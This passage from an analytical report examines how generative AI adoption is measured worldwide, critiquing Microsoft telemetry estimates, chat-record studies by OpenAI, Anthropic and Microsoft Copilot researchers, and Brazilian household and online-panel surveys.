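The gap between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio between their adoption rates has hardly changed. In its report on early 2026, the company wrote that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North, based on increases of 2.8 percentage points there and 1.3 in the South. Relative to their starting levels, the rates rose by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter, the South's rate rose slightly faster in relative terms, by 5.2% compared with 4.7%, though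 rounding could account for the difference.

As with ChatGPT visits per head, equal percentage growth widens the gap in percentage points. That gap shows that the North is still adding more users per 100 people, but it is weak evidence that developing countries are taking up AI more slowly, and the ratio provides almost no evidence of it.

China also holds down the Southern average. It has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, and its estimated rate rose only from 16.3% to 16.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Without China, the South's rate would have risen by about 12%, slightly more than the North's. The rates in India, Mexico and Viet Nam each rose by 12% to 13%, compared with 11% in the United States. Growth was slower in Kenya, at 7%, and in the West African countries that Microsoft groups together, at 9%.

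### Countries that share an estimate

Nigeria, Niger and ten other West African countries, including Ghana and Mali, all had a rate of 10.1% in early 2026, because Microsoft had too little data to estimate any of them separately. In such cases, it pools data from neighbouring countries and gives each of them the regional average. In the paper by Misra and colleagues, 36 of the 147 economies have such a shared estimate, and 29 of the 36 are in sub-Saharan Africa. Those 29 include Nigeria, Ethiopia, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and together have about four-fifths of sub-Saharan Africa's people.

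Researchers therefore cannot use these figures to compare countries within a group, for example to find out whether Ghanaians use AI more than Malians. Nor can they use them to find out whether a policy in Ethiopia raised use there. Nigeria probably has more Windows computers than the rest of its group combined, so Niger's figure may mostly reflect AI use in Nigeria.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* names Malawi as an example of a country where AI use is low because a low-resource language dominates. But Malawi's figure is a shared estimate, an average for a group that also contains Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique. The official language of Angola and Mozambique is Portuguese, a high-resource language.

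Misra and colleagues get their oddest results when they divide these averages by each country's internet rate. They put AI use at 55% of the connected population in Burundi and 66% in Uganda, compared with 28% in the United States and 46% in Norway. Burundi and Uganda belong to an East African group with an average AI User Share of 6.4%. Only about 12% of Burundians were online according to the figures used, and 6.4% divided by 12% is roughly 55%. Uganda's internet rate was under 10%, so its result is even higher. Tanzania has the same AI User Share, but 28% of its people were online, so its result is only 23%.

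The differences between these three countries come entirely from their internet rates. In each group, the country with the lowest internet rate automatically appears to have the highest rate of AI use among people who are online. The table marks the shared estimates with a small symbol, which is easy to leave out when copying a number.

### Use among people who are online

Misra and colleagues had enough data to estimate AI use separately for 111 economies. In the 15 with the lowest rates of internet access, AI use averaged 9% of the working-age population but 23% of the connected population, compared with 20% of the connected population in the other countries. Among connected people, the rate was 34% in Zambia and 33% in Pakistan. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to AI use in countries with low internet access is getting online, and that people who do get online want AI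 as much as anyone else does.

The paper's country table doesn't reproduce the 23% and 20%. Dividing AI User Share by the connected-population figure gives the internet rate used for each country. The connected-population figure averages about 21% in the 15 countries with the lowest internet rates and about 23% in the other 94 countries with figures, so the poorly connected countries are slightly behind instead of slightly ahead. "About the same" would still be a fair summary, but the other 94 include Cambodia and Uzbekistan as well as France, so this isn't a comparison with rich countries.

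In Microsoft's totals for early 2026, 90.1% of people in the Global North were online and 27.5% of working-age people used AI. In the Global South, the figures were 65.7% and 15.4%. Dividing AI use by internet access gives an estimate of AI use among people who are online, which is 31% in the North and 23% in the South. This reduces the ratio between North and South from 1.8 to 1.3, so internet access accounts for a large part of the gap in these data, but not all of it.

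Microsoft divides AI User Share, which covers people aged 15 to 64, by the internet rate, which covers people of all ages. This mismatch overstates AI use among internet users, and the overstatement is proportionally larger in poor countries because children make up more of their population. In the imaginary poor country described earlier, 10% of working-age people used AI and 32% of the population was online. Microsoft's method would report that 31% of the connected population used AI, when the true figure was 17%. For the imaginary rich country, it would report 43% instead of 28%.

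Low internet rates are also uncertain, and the countries with the lowest estimates tend to be those where the estimate is too low, which makes AI use among connected people look too high. If Zambia's internet rate rose in proportion to the recent jump in ITU's figure for low-income countries, its estimated AI use among connected people would fall from 34% to about 25%. The floor in the device factor may further raise the results for these countries, since they are also likely to have few computers.

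Some of the country results are hard to believe. They imply that connected Pakistanis are more than three times as likely to use AI as connected Thais, and more than twice as likely as connected Bangladeshis. Misra and colleagues offer Google searches for "ChatGPT" as an outside check, and note that interest was exceptionally high in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. But this check counts against their estimate for Sri Lanka, which is only 6.2% of the working-age population and 12% of the connected population, both well below average.

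The World Bank's figures for April 2025 point to a far larger gap among people who are online, with ChatGPT use about five times as common in high-income countries as in lower-middle-income ones. Semrush's weak coverage of apps makes that gap look too large, while the faults in Microsoft's division make its gap look too small, so the true gap probably lies between the two. Better internet access would bring in new AI users under either estimate, but the number is uncertain because the people already online in a country like Zambia are likely to be better educated and better off than those who would come next. Misra and colleagues themselves warn that newly connected people may have weaker digital skills and take up AI more slowly.

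### The spread of DeepSeek

Telemetry can detect a new tool's arrival within weeks. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a free chatbot that could compete with the best American ones. Misra and colleagues estimate that AI use in China then rose from 8% of working-age people to 20%, or more than 195 million users, while use in the United States stayed at around 25%. These figures are three-month averages. Their country table gives China only 15.4% because it pools data from before and after the launch.

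In the later reports, China's figure is 16.3% for the second half of 2025 and 16.4% for early 2026, below the earlier 20%. Some of the new users may have stopped using AI, or Microsoft may have calculated the later figures differently. People may also have moved to services Microsoft wasn't tracking. The original paper's list of 19 services leaves out Doubao, a very popular Chinese chatbot.

Microsoft found that DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market outside China was highest in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. American services face restrictions in several of these countries. DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe. In Africa, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek use at two to four times the level in other regions. It attributes this partly to price, since users don't need a subscription or credit card, and partly to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei, including deals with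 African telecoms firms.

Microsoft has the least data in many of the places where DeepSeek appears most popular. Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and most African countries have too little for their own estimates. DeepSeek's popularity in Africa doesn't necessarily mean that many more Africans use AI. In the West African group, AI User Share rose only from 8.7% in the first half of 2025 to 9.3% in the second. If a fifth of those users had chosen DeepSeek, they would have made up about 2% of working-age people. Some may have been new to AI and others may have switched from ChatGPT, but the published figures don't separate the two groups. Estimates based on visits to ChatGPT alone would miss anyone who uses only DeepSeek, and would probably miss a larger share of AI users in Africa than in Europe.

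## What chat records show people using it for

Browsing data and telemetry can show that someone opened ChatGPT, but not whether they wanted help with an essay, a rash or a business plan. Chatbot companies store the conversations, and several have published statistics on them. Users can also download their own chats and give them to researchers.

Chat records can't show what share of people use generative AI, because they include only people who use the product. Each set of records also covers only one product. A student in Lagos who uses only Gemini, or only the assistant in WhatsApp, is missing from all four sources discussed here. How widely the findings from these sources apply depends on whose conversations they contain.

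### Whose conversations the records contain

OpenAI has the largest collection of chat records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults used the chatbot. OpenAI's economists wrote the paper with David Deming of Harvard. Since February 2026, the company has released regular updates under the name OpenAI Signals. According to OpenAI (2026), Signals leaves out company accounts, users who give their age as under 18, and people who have opted out of having their chats used to train models. Leaving out minors must make Signals understate use for schoolwork, probably most in countries with young populations.

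*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. Claude attracts an unusual number of programmers, and computing tasks made up 36% of the conversations. Programming is a small part of ChatGPT use.

Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, with a sample covering 227 countries and territories, far more than most surveys reach. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited people through Clickworker, a website that pays for small online tasks. Each participant downloaded their complete ChatGPT history, ran a script that removed names and contact details, and was paid to upload the rest.

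| Source | Whose conversations | Period | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Signals) | Adults with personal ChatGPT accounts | July 2024 to September 2026 | Company accounts, under-18s |
| Appel and colleagues | Users of Claude's own site, in more than 150 countries | August 2025 | Companies that build Claude into their software |
| Daepp and Slaughter | 54,841 repeat users of Bing Copilot | April to September 2024 | People with fewer than five conversations |
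| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | December 2022 to February 2026 | Nearly everyone outside that line of work |

### Fast growth from a low level

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. In website data from Liu and colleagues, the use rate also grew much faster in low-income countries than in high-income ones, but the rate in low-income countries was still only 0.7% of internet users in April 2025.

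OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023. Its charts compare each region with its own starting point, so, like the earlier figures, they can't show which regions use ChatGPT most.

OpenAI reports how much each country uses ChatGPT only as a rank by messages per person. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), Brazil ranks 42nd, Mexico 54th, Haiti 82nd, Myanmar 94th and Tanzania 96th. All five had climbed at least five places in a quarter. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) cites similar climbs by Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica as evidence that the adoption gap is closing.

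A country can rise in a ranking of messages per person while falling further behind the leader. If it goes from 10 messages per person to 11, it overtakes a neighbour that stays at 10.5. But if the leading country goes from 200 to 240 over the same period, the leader now sends about 22 times as many messages per person as the first country, up from 20 times. Ranks also don't show how large a gap is, such as whether Brazilians send half as many messages as Americans or a tenth as many.

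Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that usage no longer differs much between people in Brazil and the United States. Similarweb's traffic shares imply roughly twice as many chatbot visits per person in the United States as in Brazil, but they exclude phone apps, which may matter more in Brazil. The Gazette article also names South Korea and Chile as middle-income countries where adoption is growing faster than in the wealthiest ones. The World Bank classes both as high-income, so they are weak evidence about developing countries.

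Anthropic does publish a measure of the level, though only for Claude:

usage index = country's share of Claude conversations ÷ country's share of the working-age population

A country with 2% of working-age people and 1% of conversations has an index of 0.5. In August 2025 the index was 4.6 for Singapore and 2.9 for Canada, but 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Singapore therefore had 23 times as many conversations per working-age person as Nigeria.

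The index counts conversations, not people, so it combines the share of people who use Claude with how much each of them uses it. It is also relative to the rest of the world, so Nigeria's index would fall if its use doubled while use elsewhere tripled. Claude use is a poor proxy for generative AI use as a whole. Singapore's index is 17 times India's, but Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025 put the share of working-age people using any AI tool about four times as high in Singapore as in India.

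Across countries, 1% higher GDP per person goes with a 0.7% higher index, according to Anthropic, so a country twice as rich as another would have about 60% more Claude use per person. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries. If so, the worldwide pattern comes mainly from the difference between rich countries and the rest, and income explains little of the variation in Claude use among middle-income countries.

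Data on Claude use do not show the gap between countries closing. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the top 20 countries' share of per-person use, summed across countries, had risen from 45% to 48%.

### Schoolwork in poorer countries

The Copilot study is the best source for comparing what people in different countries use a chatbot for. Daepp and Slaughter randomly sampled up to 250 users from each country or territory, and took up to 20 conversations from each user, totaling 686,722 conversations. The sample averages 242 users per country, so a small island carries about as much weight as India. This suits comparisons between countries, but the totals don't describe the typical Copilot user.

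Daepp and Slaughter sorted the conversations into five categories that economists use to study how people spend their time: schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. Paid work includes looking for a job, and personal care includes health. An AI model summarised each user's conversations, then used the summary to help classify each conversation. The summary matters because a question about photosynthesis counts as schooling if a pupil asks it but as work if a teacher does.

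The categories are still hard to apply. In a test on 756 conversations, two human reviewers agreed 69.8% of the time, and the model's labels matched one reviewer's 73.8% of the time.

Schooling was the most common main purpose for using Copilot in about two-thirds of countries. About 58% of users had at least one conversation about schooling, and more than half of them used Copilot mostly for that. More users, 68%, had at least one conversation for leisure, but only 31% of those users used it mostly for leisure.

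Daepp and Slaughter then compared users' main purposes with GDP per person, using rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put countries in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Main purpose | Rank correlation with GDP per person |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.64 |
| Paid work | −0.38 |
| Personal care | 0.52 |
| Leisure | 0.69 |
| Household tasks | 0.76 |

The poorer the country, the more its users tended to concentrate on schooling and, less strongly, on paid work. Studies of the early internet found instead that disadvantaged people spent more of their time online on entertainment.

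The five correlations are linked because each user has one main purpose, so the shares in a country add up to 100%. A large share for leisure in rich countries leaves less room for schooling. The correlations also don't mean that more people study with AI in poor countries. The imaginary poor country described earlier had 550,000 AI users, and the rich country of the same size had 2.6 million. If half of the users in the poor country and a quarter of those in the rich one mainly did schoolwork, that would be 275,000 people in the poor country and 650,000 in the rich one.

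Daepp and Slaughter offer three explanations for the pattern and don't choose between them. One is that students everywhere take up chatbots first, and poorer countries are at an earlier stage of adoption. Students would then make up a larger share of users in Malawi than in France, even if both countries went through the same stages. In 2024 this effect may have been stronger where chatbots worked badly in local languages, because many of the people who could comfortably use one in English were probably students or graduates.

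Another possible explanation is that professionals in rich countries paid for a better chatbot, leaving free Copilot to people who wanted it for other things. This would explain why work made up a smaller share of use in rich countries, but it fits the schooling result less well. If professionals left, schooling's share should have risen along with leisure's, unless students left too.

The remaining explanation is that people in poorer countries need different things from a chatbot. A student who has too few teachers and can't pay for a tutor has more to gain from free help with algebra. Age may also matter, since poorer countries tend to have younger populations. In India, people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of ChatGPT messages, compared with about a third worldwide, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026).

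Data from Claude make it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to Copilot. Anthropic's January 2026 index found that coursework's share of use was highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per person, while the share of personal use was highest in rich countries (Anthropic, 2026). Claude and Copilot attract different people, so differences in who chooses each product are unlikely to produce the same result in both. The pattern could still reflect the stage of adoption, real differences in need, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by following countries over time. If schoolwork's share falls steeply as use spreads in Kenya or Viet Nam, the stage of adoption probably explains much of the pattern.

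### Work, coursework and personal use in four countries

The 1,252 participants in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study donated 202,590 conversations. Software sorted the conversations into work, coursework and personal use, following instructions that Anthropic had published for Claude. Most conversations in each of the four countries were personal. Overall, 20.8% were for work and 19.6% for coursework.

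| Country | Donors | Personal use, share of conversations | Prominent topics, with share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 61.5% | Health and wellness (8.0%), earning money online (5.7%) |
| Nigeria | 243 | 55.0% | Current affairs (7.0%) |
| Brazil | 246 | 63.7% | Health and wellness (9.2%), self-reflection (5.5%) |
| Pakistan | 206 | 55.4% | Urdu–English translation (7.2%), earning money online (5.9%) |

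These figures describe people who do small paid tasks online, not Indians or Nigerians in general. Many of the donors are students and few have salaried office jobs, so their work conversations are often about CVs, job applications and messages to clients. People who earn money through a site like Clickworker are also unusually likely to ask a chatbot how to earn money online. A few heavy users also strongly influence the results, since half the donors had 60 conversations or fewer but the average was 162.

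Three-quarters of the donors in India and Pakistan were men. Coursework made up 26% of Indian women's conversations and 18% of Indian men's. This was the only gender difference in purpose that remained statistically significant after Roy Chowdhury and Garimella corrected for multiple comparisons. A sample with as many women as men would probably have shown more coursework in India. OpenAI's estimates from users' first names suggest that Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali have some of the most male-dominated ChatGPT use, so national figures there mostly reflect men's use.

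Several of these sources cover India, so their results can be compared. Work made up 18.5% of the Indian donors' conversations, but OpenAI classed about 35% of Indian messages as work-related in late 2025, slightly above its global figure of about 30%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the donors' low figure to a young sample with many students. But age can't explain much of the gap with OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI's Indian users are about as young as the donors.

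A more likely cause is that few of the donors were office workers. The two studies also use different units. OpenAI reports shares of messages rather than conversations, and a long exchange about a spreadsheet may contain many more messages than a question about a recipe. The trends differ too. In OpenAI's data, work was the main use in India until early 2025, whereas about 80% of the Indian donors' conversations had been unrelated to work since mid-2024.

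The measured share of programming depends even more on which product is studied. Coding accounts for over half of Claude use in India, compared with roughly a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues also find a higher share of coding in other countries with low use per person, and suggest that use diversifies as adoption grows. Among the Indian donors, programming made up 7.6% of ChatGPT conversations, although OpenAI reports that Indians ask ChatGPT about coding at nearly three times the rate of the median country. The Claude figure mainly reflects the many programmers among Claude's Indian users, so it is not a good estimate of coding's share of all AI use in India.

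### Uses that company categories hide

OpenAI sorts conversations into 24 topics and groups these under broad headings. Three of the headings, practical guidance, seeking information and writing, make up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use worldwide. The donated chats show a similar pattern, with 28.8% practical guidance, 22.0% seeking information and 21.5% writing. At this level of detail, people in Karachi and Chicago appear to use ChatGPT for the same things.

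Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore also looked for topics without deciding in advance what they would be. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so similar conversations have similar numbers. Software grouped each country's conversations into 500 small clusters, then merged these into 36 to 53 topics per country. AI models named the topics, and the researchers reviewed the names.

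This method separated uses that OpenAI's headings combine. "Practical guidance" can cover questions about chest pain, fasting and making money from YouTube videos. Health was the largest topic in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. OpenAI has a translation category, but it doesn't specify the languages, so it can't show how often Pakistanis use ChatGPT to deal with English.

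People may discuss a subject that doesn't appear among their country's discovered topics. Religion is a separate topic only in Nigeria and Pakistan, but one of the Brazilian conversations that the researchers read begins with a verse of scripture. The researchers clustered each country's conversations separately, so religious questions in Brazil may have been too few, or too mixed up with other subjects, to form their own topic.

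Even accurate categories may not show the purpose of a conversation. After OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, it found that 7.8% of messages worldwide, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, involved making, finding or analysing images and other media. This "multimedia" category includes both a bakery's advertisement and a birthday joke, although only the advertisement might affect someone's income.

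OpenAI also divides messages into asking for information, doing a task, and expressing, which includes sharing feelings. Software classified about a fifth of the donors' recent conversations as expressing, up from a few percent three years earlier. The recent figure is too high. A researcher labelled 194 conversations by hand and found that only 35% of those the software had called expressing belonged in that group, and that the software had missed 22% of the conversations that did. If those error rates apply generally, the true share is about 9%.

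Most of these conversations also contained a request. One Nigerian user had paid an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. Some users described their symptoms or a relationship at length before asking for advice. A system that must label each conversation as either emotional or informational will misclassify many such conversations.

Anthropic's distinction between automation and augmentation raises a similar problem. Appel and colleagues count a conversation as automation if the user hands Claude a task to complete, and as augmentation if the user asks for explanations, seeks feedback or works on something with Claude step by step. After adjusting for differences in the tasks, they found that automation was more common in countries with low Claude use.

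This doesn't show that AI is replacing more workers in those countries, because a chat also counts as automation when a pupil pastes in a homework question and copies out the answer. So does one in which a freelancer in Manila asks for a product description and then spends an hour rewriting it, since the rewriting happens outside the chat. Companies' automated use of Claude would be more relevant to jobs, but Anthropic doesn't break it down by country.

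### What a count of work use leaves out

Most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work. Chatterji and colleagues found that the non-work share of messages rose from 53% to more than 70%, although the number of work messages also grew. The non-work share is about 65% in India, according to OpenAI, and 79% among the donors in the four countries. Claude, by contrast, is used most often for work.

These figures leave out company accounts, so they understate work use. This probably matters less in poorer countries, where fewer firms are likely to buy such accounts. The donation study's software, however, tended to overstate work use. Its most common mistake was to label personal conversations as work, which it did in 15 of the 194 checked by hand.

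A study that asked the donors only about AI at work would therefore miss nearly four-fifths of their conversations. About a quarter of those would be coursework. Using AI for coursework may raise students' earnings years later if it helps them learn, or lower their earnings if it replaces learning. According to the World Bank's *AI Chatbots*, requests for tutoring or teaching make up 10% of all ChatGPT messages.

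Much of the rest is what economists call household production, the unpaid work people do for themselves and their families. When a Pakistani woman uses ChatGPT to translate a hospital letter for her father, she may save a translator's fee or a day's travel. No employer records the gain, and GDP doesn't include it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that such uses matter most where professional help is scarce, and point out that India, Brazil and Pakistan have far fewer doctors per person than rich countries.

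Work and personal use are also harder to tell apart where many people work for themselves. If a woman who sells meals from her kitchen asks how to get more servings from a bag of rice, software could reasonably class the question as either cooking or business. Some income-earning use in developing countries is therefore probably counted as personal.

A topic's share of conversations can differ from the share of people who use AI for it and from its share of the benefits. Someone with ten work conversations and ninety personal ones still uses AI at work, so a survey of workers could find widespread use even if few conversations are about work. One work conversation that wins a contract may also be worth more than dozens about football. Chat records don't show how much either is worth, because they contain the question and the answer but not what the person did next. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella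 could see that people asked about their symptoms, but not whether the advice was correct or whether it led anyone to see a doctor earlier or later.

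## Surveys of people

Unlike chat records, surveys can cover people who don't use chatbots and their reasons for not using them. They also record age, schooling and income, which website data and telemetry mostly lack. But their results depend on who agrees to answer and what people remember, so two surveys of the same country can produce very different estimates. In 2025 the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br ran one survey door to door and another online. The door-to-door survey found that 32% of internet users had used generative AI, while the online survey's results imply about 58%.

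### How the design changes the answer

In a household survey, interviewers visit a random sample of homes. Each resident has a known probability of selection, so statisticians can calculate how far chance might have shifted the result. An online panel is a pool of internet users who have agreed to answer questionnaires, usually for payment. The survey company fills quotas from this pool, such as a set number of women over 60 in the north-east. Nobody knows how likely each person was to join, and people who join may differ from their neighbours in ways the quotas don't cover.

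Question wording can affect survey results as much as sampling does. For *Transformação Digital nos Pequenos Negócios 2025* (2025), Sebrae, Brazil's small-business support agency, asked people which digital tools they had used, at work or elsewhere. The report counts satellite navigation, used by 83%, and facial recognition, used by 77%, as AI, but only 51% had used ChatGPT, DeepSeek or similar text tools. A headline could therefore give either 83% or 51% as the share who "use AI".

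Headlines can also misreport what a survey asked. Bahia Notícias' *Mais da metade dos brasileiros usa IA para suporte emocional* ("More than half of Brazilians use AI for emotional support") covers another Cetic.br survey, of 2,500 internet users aged over 16. Cetic.br asked AI users what kinds of information they gave the tools, and 54% of these users, not of all Brazilians, said "feelings and emotions". That could include people who weren't seeking emotional support, such as someone who told ChatGPT how angry they were while asking for help with a letter to their landlord.

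The reference period changes the result because many people use AI only occasionally. Cetic.br's *Usuários de ferramenta de inteligência artificial, por frequência de uso* (2026), a table from the same survey, reports that 29% of AI users used the tools daily or almost daily. Another 33% used them at least once a week and 16% at least once a month. The rest used them less often or couldn't remember. Of 100 people who have used generative AI, about 78 would therefore count as users in a survey about the past month, 62 in one about the past week and 29 in one about daily use.

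Asking about a shorter period also tends to widen the gaps between groups. Brazilian surveys sort households into economic classes from A (the richest) to E. Among AI users, 39% of those in classes A and B used the tools daily or nearly so, compared with 20% in classes D and E. The share was 30% in cities and 17% in rural areas. It was 33% among users who had both a phone and a computer, and 16% among those who had only a phone. A survey that asks only whether people have used AI would not show these differences.

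Official surveys also cover different age groups. Mexico's household survey covers people aged 6 and over, Brazil's covers those aged 10 and over, Chile's reports internet use for those aged 16 and over, and Spain reports AI use for those aged 16 to 74. In Brazil, only 6% of internet users aged 60 and over had used generative AI, and leaving them out would raise the national rate from 32% to about 36%.

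### Brazil's household survey

TIC Domicílios, a door-to-door survey in Brazil, has run every year since 2005 and first covered generative AI in 2025. According to Cetic.br's *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025), interviewers spoke to 24,535 people aged 10 and over between March and August. Among internet users, 32% had used a generative AI tool, which represents about 50 million people.

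The press release describes AI as "part of the routine" of these people, but the survey asked whether they had used it, not how often. Neither the release nor the presentation of results gives a reference period for the question. Someone who tried ChatGPT once may therefore be among the 50 million.

Sampling error is small for the national figure. Cetic.br interviewed an estimated 21,000 internet users. If it had chosen them entirely at random, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring homes, and neighbours tend to be alike, but it is unlikely to exceed about two points.

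Cetic.br's *TIC Domicílios 2025* (2025), the presentation of results, gives the rates by group and how many people in each group are online. The last column below multiplies the first two to estimate AI use among everyone in the group.

| Group | Online | Internet users who had used generative AI | Everyone in the group who had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aged 10 and over | 85% | 32% | 27% |
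| Men | 82% | 35% | 29% |
| Women | 88% | 30% | 26% |
| Aged 10 to 15 | 94% | 40% | 38% |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 95% | 55% | 52% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 95% | 44% | 42% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 92% | 30% | 28% |
| Aged 45 to 59 | 86% | 18% | 15% |
| Aged 60 and over | 54% | 6% | 3% |
| Higher education | 98% | 59% | 58% |
| Secondary education | 91% | 29% | 26% |
| Elementary education | 74% | 17% | 13% |
| Class A | 99% | 69% | 68% |
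| Class B | 95% | 52% | 49% |
| Class C | 87% | 32% | 28% |
| Classes D and E | 74% | 16% | 12% |

The gap between men and women is small, and it shrinks further in the last column because more women are online. The gap between classes grows from about four to one among internet users to nearly six to one among everyone.

The figure for elementary education is a misleading measure of adults' AI use, because that group presumably includes most children aged 10 to 15, who use AI more than the average Brazilian. The rate among internet users who left school after elementary education is probably below 10%.

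AI use varies less by type of employment than by class. Among workers who were online, 43% of those in the formal sector had used generative AI, compared with 33% of informal workers. Half of all AI users had used it for work, and this was nearly as common among informal workers who used AI (59%) as among formal ones (65%). These shares are much higher than the share of work-related chats among those donated to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, because they count people rather than conversations.

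The press release also reports that 86% of students used AI for research or schoolwork. This is almost certainly 86% of the students who used AI, since Cetic.br asked only AI users what they used it for. Only 40% of internet users aged 10 to 15 had used AI at all.

Internet users who hadn't used generative AI could give several reasons. The most common was lack of interest or need (76%), followed by worries about security or privacy (63%), lack of skill (58%) and not knowing that such tools existed (52%). Price wasn't among the listed reasons. Among those with only elementary education, 65% cited lack of skill and 63% cited not knowing about the tools. The reasons are hard to rank by importance, because someone who has never heard of ChatGPT can't judge well whether they need it. Some of the 76% might become interested if they saw a friend use it.

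The estimate of 50 million AI users depends on the number of people online, which also comes from a survey. Cetic.br counts 157 million internet users, while Brazil's statistics office, IBGE, counted 168.7 million in 2025, according to TeleSíntese's *Uso da internet supera 90% da população pela primeira vez* (2026). Applying the 32% rate to IBGE's count would give 54 million AI users.

News reports about newer surveys raise the same problem. Santiago (2026), in *IA faz parte da rotina de mais da metade dos brasileiros*, reports that AI is part of the routine of more than half of Brazilians. Half would be 79 million people if the figure covers only internet users as Cetic.br counts them, or 92 million if it covers everyone aged 10 and over. AI use in Brazil has very probably grown since 2025, but the difference between the new figure and 32% would measure that growth only if both surveys had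 asked similar people a similar question.

### The same institute's online panel

Cetic.br's online survey ran from 12 August to 30 September 2025, just as the household survey was ending. According to Cetic.br's *Information Integrity* (2026), the polling firm Quaest contacted about 16,000 members of a commercial panel, all aged 16 or over, and 5,250 responded. Respondents received incentives for taking part.

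The report on the survey gives use by product but no overall rate. ChatGPT came first, at 47% of internet users, followed by the assistant in WhatsApp (42%), Gemini (30%) and Copilot (14%). Cetic.br's *Usuários de Internet que usaram ferramenta de IA generativa, por ferramenta utilizada* gives the detailed figures and marks 42% of respondents "does not apply" for every product. These are most likely people who had already said they didn't use generative AI, which would leave 58% who did. In any case, the overall rate can't be much below 47%, because that many had used ChatGPT.

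Panels like this one normally over-represent some groups, so Cetic.br gives each respondent a weight. It first combines the panel data with data from an earlier household survey. It then uses a statistical model to estimate, from characteristics such as age and schooling, how likely each panel member would have been to appear in the household sample. The weight is based on the inverse of that probability. Finally, Cetic.br adjusts the weights until the panel's totals match those of the household survey. If a group makes up 4% of internet users but only 2% of the panel, each of its members counts roughly twice.

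Weighting works only if panel members use AI about as much as other internet users of the same age, schooling and class. The household survey suggests they don't. The two surveys give fairly similar rates of AI use for people with higher education, at 67% in the panel and 59% in the household survey. But in classes D and E, the panel implies 58% and the household survey found 16%. For people aged 60 and over, the figures are 40% and 6%.

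A poor or elderly Brazilian who answers web questionnaires for a reward is probably unusually comfortable online. Suppose that one in five internet users in classes D and E is this comfortable online, and that 60% of them use AI, compared with 5% of the rest. The true rate is then 16%. A panel that recruits only from that fifth will produce an estimate of 60%, even if each respondent is counted two or three times.

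The panel's figures imply that 60% of women and 56% of men had used generative AI, whereas the household survey found higher use among men. They also put use at 59% among city dwellers and 54% among rural residents. The panel probably understates this gap, since it greatly understates the differences between classes.

### How much of the gap other differences explain

The two surveys also differ in age range and timing. The panel excludes children aged 10 to 15, who use AI more than average. Excluding them from the household survey too would lower its rate by about one percentage point and widen the gap. The panel took place a few months later, and growth in AI use over that time might account for a few points of the gap.

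The difference in devices explains little of the panel's higher rate of generative AI use. In the household survey, 65% of internet users went online only by phone. The panel's results for each type of user imply that only 40% to 50% of its members did so, even after weighting. Half of the panel's phone-only users had used generative AI, compared with 65% of those with both a phone and a computer. Giving the panel the same device mix as the household survey would therefore lower its rate only from 58% to about 55%.

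Naming WhatsApp's assistant may have reminded some people of use they would otherwise have forgotten, but this effect is also limited. At most 11% of the panel had used some AI tool but not ChatGPT, and the panel's rate of ChatGPT use alone is 15 points above the household survey's rate for all tools. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the kind of people who join panels.

The household survey's figures may still be somewhat too low. Cetic.br also runs TIC Kids Online Brasil, which interviewed 2,370 people aged 9 to 17 in person between March and September 2025. About 60% had used AI for schoolwork, according to Fundação Telefônica Vivo's *Divulgada pesquisa sobre o uso da internet por crianças e adolescentes* (2025). In the household survey, only 40% of internet users aged 10 to 15 reported any use of generative AI. Part of the difference arises because TIC Kids Online Brasil includes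 16- and 17-year-olds. The rest may come from the questions, since a child may remember getting help with homework more readily than using "generative AI".

Household surveys also miss people who don't answer the door. Cetic.br added extra areas to its 2025 sample because response rates had fallen in some places. If students and young workers are the hardest to find at home, the survey will reach too few heavy users, although weighting by age corrects some of this. For generative AI use among Brazilian internet users in mid-2025, 32% is a better estimate than 58%, and much better for poor and elderly users, but the true rate could well have been several points above 32%.

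### Commercial panels

For many countries, the most widely quoted survey figures come from GWI, a London market-research firm that surveys internet users aged 16 and over. PhilSTAR Life's *Pinoys among top ChatGPT users in the world* (2025) gives GWI's results for the second quarter of 2025, which it took from a report by the media companies Meltwater and We Are Social. In Kenya, 49.5% of internet users had used ChatGPT in the past month, compared with 49.1% in Brazil, 48.4% in Malaysia and 42.4% in the Philippines. Kenya ranked first in the world, ahead of Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

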